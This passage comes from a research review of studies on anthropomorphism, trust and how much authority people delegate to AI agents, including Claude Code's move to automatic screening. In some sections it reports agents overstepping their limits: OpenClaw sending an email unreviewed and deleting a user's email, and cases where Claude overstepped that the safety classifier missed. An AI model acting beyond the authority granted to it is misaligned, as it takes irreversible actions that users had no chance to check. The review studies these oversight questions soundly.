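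Attributing more of a mind to models did not go with trusting them more. People who had watched the companion video rated their trust in models' output at 4.3, significantly lower than the 4.8 from people who had watched the tool video. The other two groups' ratings were in between. The tool video may have led to higher trust because it was about what models are good at.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants and also measured reliance. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there was completely banned. The researchers measured reliance by how often a person's answer agreed with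 Theta's.

| Video | Overall agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences are not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the videos, but probably not a large one.

People who had watched the machine video did agree with fewer of Theta's self-contradictory responses, 57% compared with 62% across all groups. Someone who ignored Theta and guessed between the two options would agree with it half the time, so 57% suggests very little reliance. The same viewers agreed with 87% of the consistent responses, slightly more than the average of 85%, so the video apparently made them more selective rather than more distrustful.

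This matters for overreliance because a careful reader can catch a contradiction, but most participants had no way to catch a wrong answer that was consistent, since the researchers had chosen questions outside common knowledge. People agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

Using Theta also weakened some of the beliefs the videos produced. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated models' cognitive capacities before answering the questions gave an average of 5.8, while those who rated them afterward gave 5.4. The difference was similar among people who watched the tool video. Experience with a model can therefore correct a first impression, but half of Theta's responses were self-contradictory, and a more reliable model might have strengthened the same beliefs.

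### Attributing thought and attributing feeling

People who say a model has a mind may mean that it reasons well, that it feels things, or that it has good intentions. These beliefs may affect trust differently. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined how the first two relate to people's willingness to take a model's advice.

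Researchers asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states, from 1 to 100. The ratings fell into two groups, which they call intelligence (such as knowing, planning and reasoning) and experience (such as fear, pleasure and guilt). The average was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants also rated whether ChatGPT was conscious, and 43% gave the lowest possible score.

In a separate task, each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control the advice. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy stayed at 63% because the advice was right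 about as often as they were.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it took slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts, but they did not test this explanation.

People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of it (a correlation of −0.10). A statistical comparison gave strong evidence against any positive relationship between this belief and taking ChatGPT's advice.

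Stated trust still correlated with switching, at 0.41 for general trust in ChatGPT's advice and 0.58 for trust in its advice on this task. Squaring these correlations shows that general trust accounts for about 17% of the variation in advice-taking and task-specific trust for about 34%. An employer who wants to know how staff use an agent will learn more by asking about one task than about AI in general, and more still by watching what they accept.

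All of these relationships are correlations, and people who like taking advice may also tend to rate ChatGPT as intelligent. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, avoided this problem by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high warmth and competence, in every combination. They had 58 people talk to each version. Another 57 talked to versions that differed in cognitive empathy, where the chatbot works out what the user is thinking or feeling, and affective empathy, where it appears to share the feeling.

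The table shows how much the average rating rose between the lowest and highest level of each trait, on seven-point scales.

| Trait of the chatbot | Rise in stated trust | Rise in how human it seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.3 | No significant effect |
| Warmth | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | 0.5 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, almost four times that of warmth, but no effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Warmth did the most to make it seem human. The effects of warmth and competence were additive, so a friendly manner increased trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one. That is a reason for caution, since friendliness was no guide to whether the answers were right. Still, trust depended much more on competence, as well-calibrated trust should. The participants, mostly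 students, only gave ratings and made no decisions based on the chatbot's advice.

When a user thinks an agent is loyal, the most relevant kind of trust is the belief that it means well. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this belief separately from other kinds of trust in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* They showed 270 American Reddit users a page with a built-in AI assistant and asked whether the assistant seemed able, principled (integrity) and attentive to the user's interests (benevolence). People who thought the assistant was intelligent rated it higher on all three. After controlling for perceived intelligence, the researchers found that people who saw the assistant as more like a person rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably higher on ability or integrity.

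Mao and colleagues measured stated trust only once, so they cannot tell which judgment came first. If the pattern holds for agents, an accountant who thinks of her agent as a person will be more confident that it is on her side. That confidence has no bearing on whether the agent can tell apart two clients with the same surname. A single question about "trust" would not separate her confidence in the agent's intentions from her confidence in its ability.

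Users' knowledge of the subject may also affect how they respond to a humanlike chatbot. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested a chatbot for financial decisions on 1,256 people. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted its competence more, and therefore saw less risk in following its recommendation. Among people who knew a lot, those who found it more humanlike saw more risk. The study measured stated trust and perceived risk, and the researchers could not assign how humanlike each user found the chatbot. But the result is worrying because people often delegate the work they understand least.

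### Does a more humanlike system earn more trust?

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust a product more when it is described in humanlike terms. They wrote short descriptions of 16 fictitious products, such as a legal adviser and a self-driving vehicle, each in a humanlike and a plain version. The humanlike versions presented the product as a thinker that knows or decides, an agent that monitors or chooses, something biological with neurons, or a speaker that tells users things. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one in each style, and chose the one they would trust more or the one they thought would give better output.

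Overall, people were no more likely to choose the humanlike description, but the effect depended on the product and the kind of language. In the first of two rounds, people favored descriptions of a product as a thinker in 363 of 642 choices about personal trust (57%). Since these descriptions attribute intelligence to the product, the result fits what Colombatto and colleagues found about advice.

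The product itself could matter more than the wording. When people compared two recommendation systems, re-Commender and IntelliTrade, about two thirds preferred re-Commender, and a majority still chose it when IntelliTrade had the humanlike description. The experiment used a weak measure of stated trust, a choice between two products that nobody could use.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's design, rather than its description, in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as cooking. On a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, participants rated it 4.0 on average in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.3 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

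People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked people to rate on a scale whether the chatbot was conscious, 75% chose the conscious end. When an open question asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People talked about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). A user who rates a chatbot as conscious may therefore not be using that idea when deciding what to delegate to it.

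In the second experiment, 400 people in each of six countries talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in how humanlike they were. The most humanlike version had a human name, used emojis and informal language, varied the speed of its replies, and showed warmth and interest in the user. Participants rated it significantly more human than the plainest version, by 0.39 points out of 5, but not more intelligent or competent.

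The researchers then measured trust with a game played for real rewards, in which a player decides how much to hand over to a partner who may or may not return a fair share. People entrusted practically the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one. The game measures behaviour, so it is closer than a rating to what the accountant does when she hands over part of her work, but it doesn't measure whether people take advice.

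Humanlike design raised stated trust in Brazil, but one humanlike version lowered it in Japan. These comparisons were exploratory, and with six countries, several versions and many measures, some differences will appear by chance. The results are therefore a better reason to test an agent in each country than to assume that Brazilians are trusting and Japanese people are wary.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues offer a plausible reason why they found no effect on money. Trust in AI may depend on whether people think it can do the job and shares their goals, and the study's design changed neither belief. A friendly chat about cooking also gives people little reason to change either belief.

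### The fear of betrayal

Some researchers expect users to trust an AI less when it seems more humanlike. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, management scholars base their argument on agency, meaning the capacity to think, plan and act. They think users who see more agency in an AI will also see it as more capable, which should raise trust. But they argue that people hate being betrayed more than they hate bad luck, and that only something with a will of its own can betray them, so users who see more agency will expect a failure to feel worse.

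The argument can be put as a simple calculation. Let q be the chance, in the user's eyes, that the agent does the job properly. G is what the user gains if it does, L is the practical loss if it does not, and B is the extra pain of feeling betrayed. The value of relying on the agent is then:

V = q × G − (1 − q) × (L + B)

Suppose the accountant sees her agent as a program. She puts q at 0.95, G at 1 and L at 8, and B is zero because a program cannot betray her. V is 0.95 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.55, so relying on it is worthwhile. Now suppose she comes to see it as a colleague with intentions. She thinks it slightly more capable, so q rises to 0.96, but being let down by a colleague would hurt, so B rises to 16. V falls to 0.96 − 0.04 × 24, or zero, so she is less willing to rely on the agent even though she trusts its ability more.

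The INSEAD scholars add that users of a simple program mainly ask whether its designers are trustworthy, but as an AI seems more independent, users judge it more on its own merits and think less about the people who built it. This shift could be a mistake when an agent has access to email, because the vendor still decides what the agent may do by default and where its data goes.

The article presents a theory without data. *Till Tech Do Us Part* tested part of it in an artificial financial market where participants could use a human adviser or an algorithm. The risk of betrayal was the same with either. Fear of betrayal made people significantly less willing to delegate to the human adviser, which cut their later earnings by 20%. The researchers found no such fear of the algorithm.

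This does not refute the theory, which predicts that people have little fear of betrayal by something that seems to have no will. A proper test would keep the adviser the same and change only how much of a will people think it has. A talkative agent might fall between the algorithm and the human.

Two earlier results would also fit the theory, but both have simpler explanations. Chen and colleagues found lower stated trust after the companion video than after the tool video, but the tool video was about useful tasks, which may have raised trust. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who attributed feelings to ChatGPT took less of its advice, but the task was comparing populations, and feelings don't help with that. Neither team asked people whether they feared betrayal.

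People can also be wary of AI without seeing it as a traitor. PsyPost (2026) describes an experiment in which players could let ChatGPT make their decisions in games with other people. The other players reacted defensively once they knew a machine was involved, even when it imitated the person it was playing for. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that people do not simply dislike or favour algorithms. They may neglect a useful system because it is opaque or because they distrust the institution behind it, yet rely too much on a faulty one.

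Even if fear of betrayal lowers trust, it may not make anyone safer, because the fear depends on how the agent seems rather than how often it fails. An accountant with this fear might look for signs that the agent is working against her, when the real danger is that it will email the wrong Mr. Jones.

### From advice to action

None of these experiments gave people an agent that could send email or change a calendar, and Chen and colleagues name delegation as a subject for future work. How well the experiments' results apply to such agents depends partly on what people could see before they decided.

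| Study | What people decided | What they had seen | Closest level of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whether to give Theta's answer as their own | The whole answer, with reasons | Act after approval |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Whether to switch to ChatGPT's choice | The choice, without reasons | Act after approval, with nothing to check |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | How much to entrust to a chatbot | A short chat on another subject | Act and report |

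The results therefore apply best to an agent that waits for approval. An accountant who thinks such an agent is very intelligent will probably accept more of its drafts, including some she should have questioned. Believing that it has feelings probably won't have this effect.

Beliefs about motives could matter more for an agent that acts first and reports later. People using ELIZA could see how bad the chatbot was, and the story about its motives had no effect on their trust. Someone who grants authority in advance, however, cannot see the particular actions they are agreeing to, so they have to rely on past results and on their idea of what the agent is like. Lee and See's account of trust based on purpose is consistent with this. The trust game is evidence against it, since people handed over money without seeing what would happen to it and human-likeness made no difference. But that experiment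 made the chatbot friendlier without suggesting that it was loyal, so it did not test the accountant's belief.

None of these experiments directly tested the accountant's belief that her agent is careful because of how she treats it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a chatbot cared about its users in general. Her belief could have a stronger effect, since it gives her a feeling of control, or a weaker one, since she may not take it seriously when a client's tax return is at stake. An experiment could test this by telling some users that courtesy makes an agent more careful, telling others that it makes no difference, and counting how many planted errors each group lets through.

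The stakes were also much lower than in an office. A wrong answer about the population of Colombia does no harm, and people may be more careful with confidential documents. But people at work may also be busier, and an accountant with 200 emails a week may be less likely to read the answers than a participant who has agreed to judge eight of them.

Finally, people may not learn from an agent's mistakes unless they find out about them. In the population task, participants were not told which answers were right. They followed ChatGPT's supposed advice as often in the second half as in the first, although it was wrong more than a third of the time, and those who happened to get better advice did not follow it more. An accountant whose agent reports each evening that it has "replied to 14 clients" is in much the same position, because the report doesn't show whether the replies were correct.

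## Whether trust turns into authority

The accountant may be happy to accept a draft she can read but not to let her agent send replies she hasn't seen, even though her opinion of the agent's ability is the same in both cases.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, call these the adoption choice and the delegation choice, and note that researchers have rarely studied them together. They recorded both in 24 quiz matches, in which 23 expert players could team up with 16 AI agents. The players made 1,440 adoption choices about suggestions they had seen, and 387 delegation choices about whether to let an agent act before they knew its answer. The teams did better than people or agents alone, but players still rejected some correct suggestions and accepted some misleading ones. When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence was close to random, so it was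 little help.

### Why a reliable agent may still need permission

As before, let p be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, and c the share of errors the accountant catches by reading everything first. An error does harm H, and she can undo a share u of that harm if she only learns about it from a report. Reading a message beforehand takes time worth t. The average cost per message is then t + p × (1 − c) × H under "act after approval" and p × (1 − u) × H under "act and report". She should let the agent act first only if:

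t > p × H × (c − u)

Suppose reading a message costs her a dollar, and p is again one in a hundred and c nine in ten. Moving an appointment to the wrong day might do $50 of harm, and a phone call might undo 80% of it. The right-hand side is 0.01 × $50 × (0.9 − 0.8), or five cents, so she should let the agent go ahead. Sending a tax return to the wrong client might do $20,000 of harm, none of which she can undo, so the right-hand side is $180. Even if the agent made that mistake only once in 10,000 times, the right-hand side would be $1.80, which is still more than a dollar, so she should read the email first.

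She can therefore trust the agent's accuracy equally in both jobs and still be right to give it more authority in one than in the other. The calculation also leaves out the discomfort of losing control and who gets the blame, both of which matter to people.

### One agent, five tasks

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

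| Task | Trust | Wish for approval first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write to a professor and send the email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Sending an email is irreversible, and someone else sees it. Pochampally and colleagues think these two features matter more than the stakes, since submitting the wrong file for a grade would be worse than sending a clumsy email. But the agent only named the file and didn't submit it, so the students could still check its answer. The students also rated the email task the least successful of the five, which may explain part of the drop in trust.

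All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without checking with them. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought something should have stopped it from sending the email until a person had reviewed the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", regret that the agent acted at all, even when it did the job adequately. It suggests that people can grant authority in an instruction and realize only afterwards that they didn't want to.

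Trust and delegation tend to rise together. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about nine tasks each, from a set of 45. On five-point scales, one point more trust in the AI went with 0.47 points more desired automation, after the researchers accounted for other attitudes and the kind of task. Two people who differ by two points in trust would differ by about one step in the automation they want, such as from "a moderate amount" of the task to "a lot". People also wanted more automation where they had already used AI for the same task. Privacy concerns made no separate difference.

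The question, however, was about how much of the task the AI should do, and someone may want an agent to do everything except the last step. One participant wanted help finding appointment times but wanted the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want this kind of bounded autonomy, but their coding of the written answers supports this only modestly. Only 8.8% of answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person. In 77% of answers about scheduling appointments, people asked the AI to carry out the task. Some of them may have taken approval for granted, as the students did with the email.

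General attitudes can matter too. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries about letting AI act as a companion, mental health adviser, teacher or doctor. The strongest predictor of willingness was trust in online information, which isn't a belief about any particular AI. Countries still differed in willingness by nearly 30 percentage points after the researchers accounted for personal attitudes. However, some of the survey's statements measured willingness to use AI more than willingness to give it authority, since a person can talk through a minor problem with a chatbot without giving it power over anything.

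### Experiments on handing over work

Researchers can learn more by giving people something to delegate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could hand over decisions about grammar, travel and images to an AI. The more strongly they believed the AI would be right, the more likely they were to delegate. The effect was weakest for images, where most people delegated anyway. General trust in automation also predicted delegation, while knowledge of AI did not. This is good evidence that beliefs can affect how much authority people grant an AI, but the beliefs were about its accuracy rather than its motives.

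A humanlike design might encourage delegation by making an agent seem better intentioned. In *Trust Formation in AI Delegation*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) combined humanlike features with explanations of the agent's choices and got opposite results in two experiments. In the online experiment, with 900 participants, adding humanlike features to an agent that explained its choices lowered trust. In the laboratory experiment, with 57 participants and eye tracking, the same combination produced the highest trust. The researchers suggest that people in the laboratory paid closer attention. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in size and participants.

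Both of these results concern trust. The project's registration, *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks* (Deng, Li and Zhang, 2024), lists trust and perceived capability separately from an "objective decision". The distinction matters for an agent that can spend money, because a shopper may find the agent trustworthy and still refuse to give it a credit card.

*The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* combines a survey of 1,007 people with a randomised experiment on 397. In the survey, people who found AI systems more trustworthy or more humanlike were more willing to delegate writing tasks to them. Perceived intelligence made no difference, perhaps because perceived trustworthiness already accounted for most of what it would add.

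In the experiment, participants wrote personal and professional texts with AI systems that differed in how humanlike they were. A more humanlike design made the system seem more trustworthy, and people used more of its text, particularly in professional writing. In the trust game run by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, by contrast, a humanlike chatbot received no more money than a plain one. People also sent the humanlike writing system more requests, which could mean they were more involved in the writing even though they used more of the system's text.

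Participants tended to underestimate how much of the text came from the AI, especially when the task was professional or the system was humanlike. Someone who makes this mistake may think they wrote, and therefore checked, sentences they only accepted. But participants could read the text before using it, so the experiment resembles "act after approval" more than any higher level.

Economists have registered an experiment that would test authority more directly, using a card game. Players look for valuable cards among 35, most of which are blank. They know from the start where one card worth 10 tokens is. They can search for the others themselves, or let an assistant search and choose for them at no cost. When the assistant succeeds, it always takes the card worth 24 tokens, while a player who succeeds can take the one worth 40, so players who delegate give up the final choice to something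 with different priorities.

Players who search for themselves pick their own chance of success, s, and pay 25 × s² tokens for it. If a failed search leaves them with the 10-token card, their average return is:

10 + 30s − 25s²

This is highest, at 19 tokens, when s is 60%. An assistant that succeeds 60% of the time brings in 18.4 tokens on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time brings in 21.2. A player who cares only about average winnings should therefore refuse the first assistant and use the second.

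Players know the assistant's success rate, and different groups get a virtual assistant with no name, one called Mary, one called James, or a human. If people gave an assistant called Mary with a 60% success rate more authority than a nameless one with the same rate, reliability could not explain the difference. The registration is only a plan, so it doesn't show how people play.

### Handing over a decision to avoid making it

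People can also delegate to avoid responsibility. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a choice between two donations. By default, $5 would pay for a mosquito net for one child, but participants could step in so that $7 would instead pay for vitamin A for seven children. They could also pass the choice to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

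In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI and 6.75% when they could give it to a person. In the second, with samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Earlier research had found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, but much of it asked them to judge hypothetical cases or other people's choices. People may feel differently when they face a hard choice themselves. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy.

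People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was larger when they had delegated to an AI. It isn't clear whether delegating caused the feeling, since people who want less responsibility may be more inclined to delegate.

The second experiment also tested whether beliefs about AI depend on having a reason to delegate. Some participants faced a real decision and others a hypothetical one. All rated AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5.

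| Result | Real decision | Hypothetical decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated when the option was an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Delegated when the option was a person | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI's ability when the option was an AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI's ability when the option was a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

People who could pass a real decision to an AI thought more highly of AI than people with a hypothetical decision, although they knew no more about it. They also rated AI slightly higher on the capacity to feel emotions, but not on the capacity to think and plan. When people could pass the decision to another person instead, whether it was real made no difference to these ratings. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people inflate their opinion of AI to justify handing over a decision they don't want to make.

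The effect is small, and the experiment can't show overreliance because a choice between two good charities has no right answer. But it suggests that wanting to delegate to an agent can lead people to think well of it, the reverse of the usual order. An accountant who dreads writing to a client about an unpaid bill may first want the agent to do it, then decide that the agent is tactful.

Reading an explanation afterwards may not correct this. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, found that people who had watched an AI make a moral decision usually chose to see its explanation. People more motivated to protect their existing views wanted it less, especially when they would have decided differently from the AI.

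### What programmers let Claude Code do

The best evidence about authority in everyday use comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before doing either unless the user changed the settings.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares users by how many sessions they have had. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

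Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. The rise in interruptions could also be a side effect of the rise in auto-approval, because users who can reject an action when asked have less need to interrupt. To see whether this is enough, suppose that users interrupt a fixed share m of turns in manually approved sessions and a fixed share a in auto-approved ones, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. The figures then give:

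0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

Solving gives m = 1% and a = 21%, so users would have to interrupt auto-approved work 21 times as often as other work. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons, such as closer attention or harder tasks. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

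Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise a long programming task, since programmers can test the result and often undo it. It would not help the accountant much, because an email is sent in a second. Anthropic also examined agents' actions through its API, the service that other companies use to build on Claude, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The high rate of auto-approval among programmers is therefore poor evidence that people would, or should, auto-approve client emails.

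### From human approval to automatic screening

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped relying on users' approval as the normal safeguard in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

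A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and users have more reasons to want a different plan.

An experiment gives better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Testers who clicked through requests quickly also saw more of them, which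 could explain part of the decline.

Automatic screening blocked 89% of the same commands. New Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used this screening by default since 14 August 2026, in what the company calls auto mode. A separate model checks actions that could do damage and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

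Of the four levels of authority, auto mode lies between "act after approval" and "act freely", with software giving the approval. Whether it increases an agent's authority depends on what the user did before. It restricts the agent for users who had been switching permission checks off, as happened at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions, but reduces control for anyone who had read every request carefully. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the screening missed 17%, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

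### Six explanations for growing autonomy

The rise from 20% to 40% may reflect growing trust. In the simplest version of this explanation, users see the agent succeed and so let it do more. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Growing trust could explain this pattern, but better models could explain it equally well, and the success rate depends on Claude's own judgment of which tasks succeeded.

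Anthropic argues that better models cannot be the full explanation, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out. They went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. But turn length is a different measure from auto-approval. The users in the comparison had also all signed up after 19 September 2025, so they may have had a better model by their 750th session than in their first. This makes the effects of experience and of new models hard to separate.

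Fatigue would produce the same rise in auto-approval even if trust did not grow. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may turn them off because they are annoying. The testers' falling attention makes this explanation plausible, but they could not switch to auto-approve, so the experiment doesn't show how often fatigue leads users to do so.

Heavy users may also be different kinds of people from beginners. Anthropic published its analysis in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions since signing up had averaged about five a day. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve, 80 never do, and nobody changes. If eight of the auto-approvers and 12 of the others become heavy users, auto-approvers make up 20% of the beginners and 40% of the heavy users. The whole increase could therefore come from differences in who becomes a heavy user.

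Following the same people over time helps show whether trust turns into authority, but only if they stay in the study. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* surveyed Americans six times about their trust in their favourite AI and their willingness to let AI make decisions, but the number of participants fell from 1,007 to 434.

Default settings also make it harder to infer trust from autonomy. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so some of the increase may only reflect people finding the auto-approve setting they had wanted from the start. The change of default in August gave many agents more freedom without their users deciding anything, so high autonomy in sessions since then is even weaker evidence of trust.

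Finally, some users may see the agent as a cooperative partner that deserves more freedom. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, since people also correct colleagues they like. But no figure from Claude Code supports it either, because Anthropic counted users' actions and didn't measure their beliefs.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Experience of success | The same user grants more authority after good results and less after bad ones |
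| Better models | Auto-approval rises among new and experienced users alike after a release |
| Fatigue | Users switch after long runs of requests, however well the work is going |
| Selection | Future heavy users already auto-approve more in their first sessions |
| Default settings | Authority jumps when the default changes, while stated trust stays the same |
| Belief in a cooperative partner | Users with this belief grant more authority than others with the same agent, tasks and results |

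Usage records could help test the first four explanations. Testing the explanations about default settings and the belief in a partner also requires asking users what they think. The records don't show whether a user who auto-approves is watching the screen, or whether someone checks the code later. They also come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and that company benefits when customers let its agent do more.

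### Does believing in repaid respect lead to more authority?

None of the studies reviewed here tested whether people who believe a model repays respect give it more authority. The accountant's reasoning, from "I treat it well" to "it can send emails without me", is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of how common it is.

The closest study, the survey on delegating writing, measured how humanlike and trustworthy people found AI systems and how willing they were to hand over a writing task. But someone can find an AI humanlike without thinking it returns favours, and can let it write a report without letting it send one. Hüholt and Szech's results also make the direction of causation uncertain, since people may see an AI as more humanlike because they want to delegate to it.

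Wheeler and colleagues asked one question about whose interests an agent serves, in which participants rated how far it might put its provider's business goals ahead of their own needs. The researchers left the answers out of their main analysis of how much automation people wanted. The question is also about the company's motives, not how the user treats the agent.

Researchers could test this directly by telling some users that courtesy makes an agent more careful and others that it makes no difference. Every user would then get the same agent, with the same record, and choose which of the four levels of authority to give it for several tasks, including one that could not be undone.

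## What calling an agent an employee does to checking

Some companies encourage managers to think of an agent as a colleague by giving it a name, a job description and a place on the organization chart. This could lead managers to give the agent more authority, or to check its work less carefully while its authority stays the same.

### Agents on the organization chart

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI employee as an agent that an organization has given a standard role, for example with access to data, a set of tasks or some authority to act. The technology is often the same as in an agent that people use as a tool. Its example is an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. Heath Ledger matches invoices to purchase orders, asks for missing documents and schedules routine payments by itself,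 but it cannot release money until a manager signs off.

Real companies describe agents in similar ways. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers about an agent with a job description and targets to hit, "just like anyone else". In a Harvard Business Review article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, the same team (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders who do this expect it to make the technology feel less foreign to staff or to show investors and customers that the company is ambitious about AI. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that Wiles became interested after two human resources executives said at a conference that treating agents as employees raised productivity.

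In January 2026 the team surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, about 85% of them in the United States. Of the respondents, 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

These figures are shares of managers, although Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports the first as "twenty-three percent of firms". The difference matters because big companies employ more managers and are also more likely to put agents on charts. Of the managers who reported agents on charts, 31% worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the other managers.

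The 23% may also be too high. Managers who reported agents on charts were more likely to say yes to almost every question about their company's attitude to AI. They more often said that it presented AI as a teammate (51% against 24%), that it presented AI as a tool (76% against 56%), and even that it discouraged the use of AI (18% against 9%). Some of these managers may simply tend to tick "yes", though large companies can also send mixed messages.

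### The same documents from three authors

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues invited the managers to an experiment. Of the 857 who took part, 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers budget documents. Everyone in a field reviewed the same documents, but each manager read one of three accounts of who had drafted them.

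| Supposed author | What the manager read | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | You used an AI tool, which you recently started using | 261 |
| AI employee | ALEX-3, your AI employee, has reported to you for six months and is on the organization chart | 274 |
| Human employee | Alex, your employee, has reported to you for six months and is on the organization chart | 278 |

The accounts differ in more than the word "employee". A manager might check ALEX-3 less because it has had six months to prove itself, or because someone else has done the drafting. Comparing ALEX-3 with the human Alex helps to rule out these explanations, since he had the same six months and the same place on the chart.

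The researchers scored each review in a way that rewards finding errors and penalizes flagging things that are correct. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the errors that the manager flagged. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

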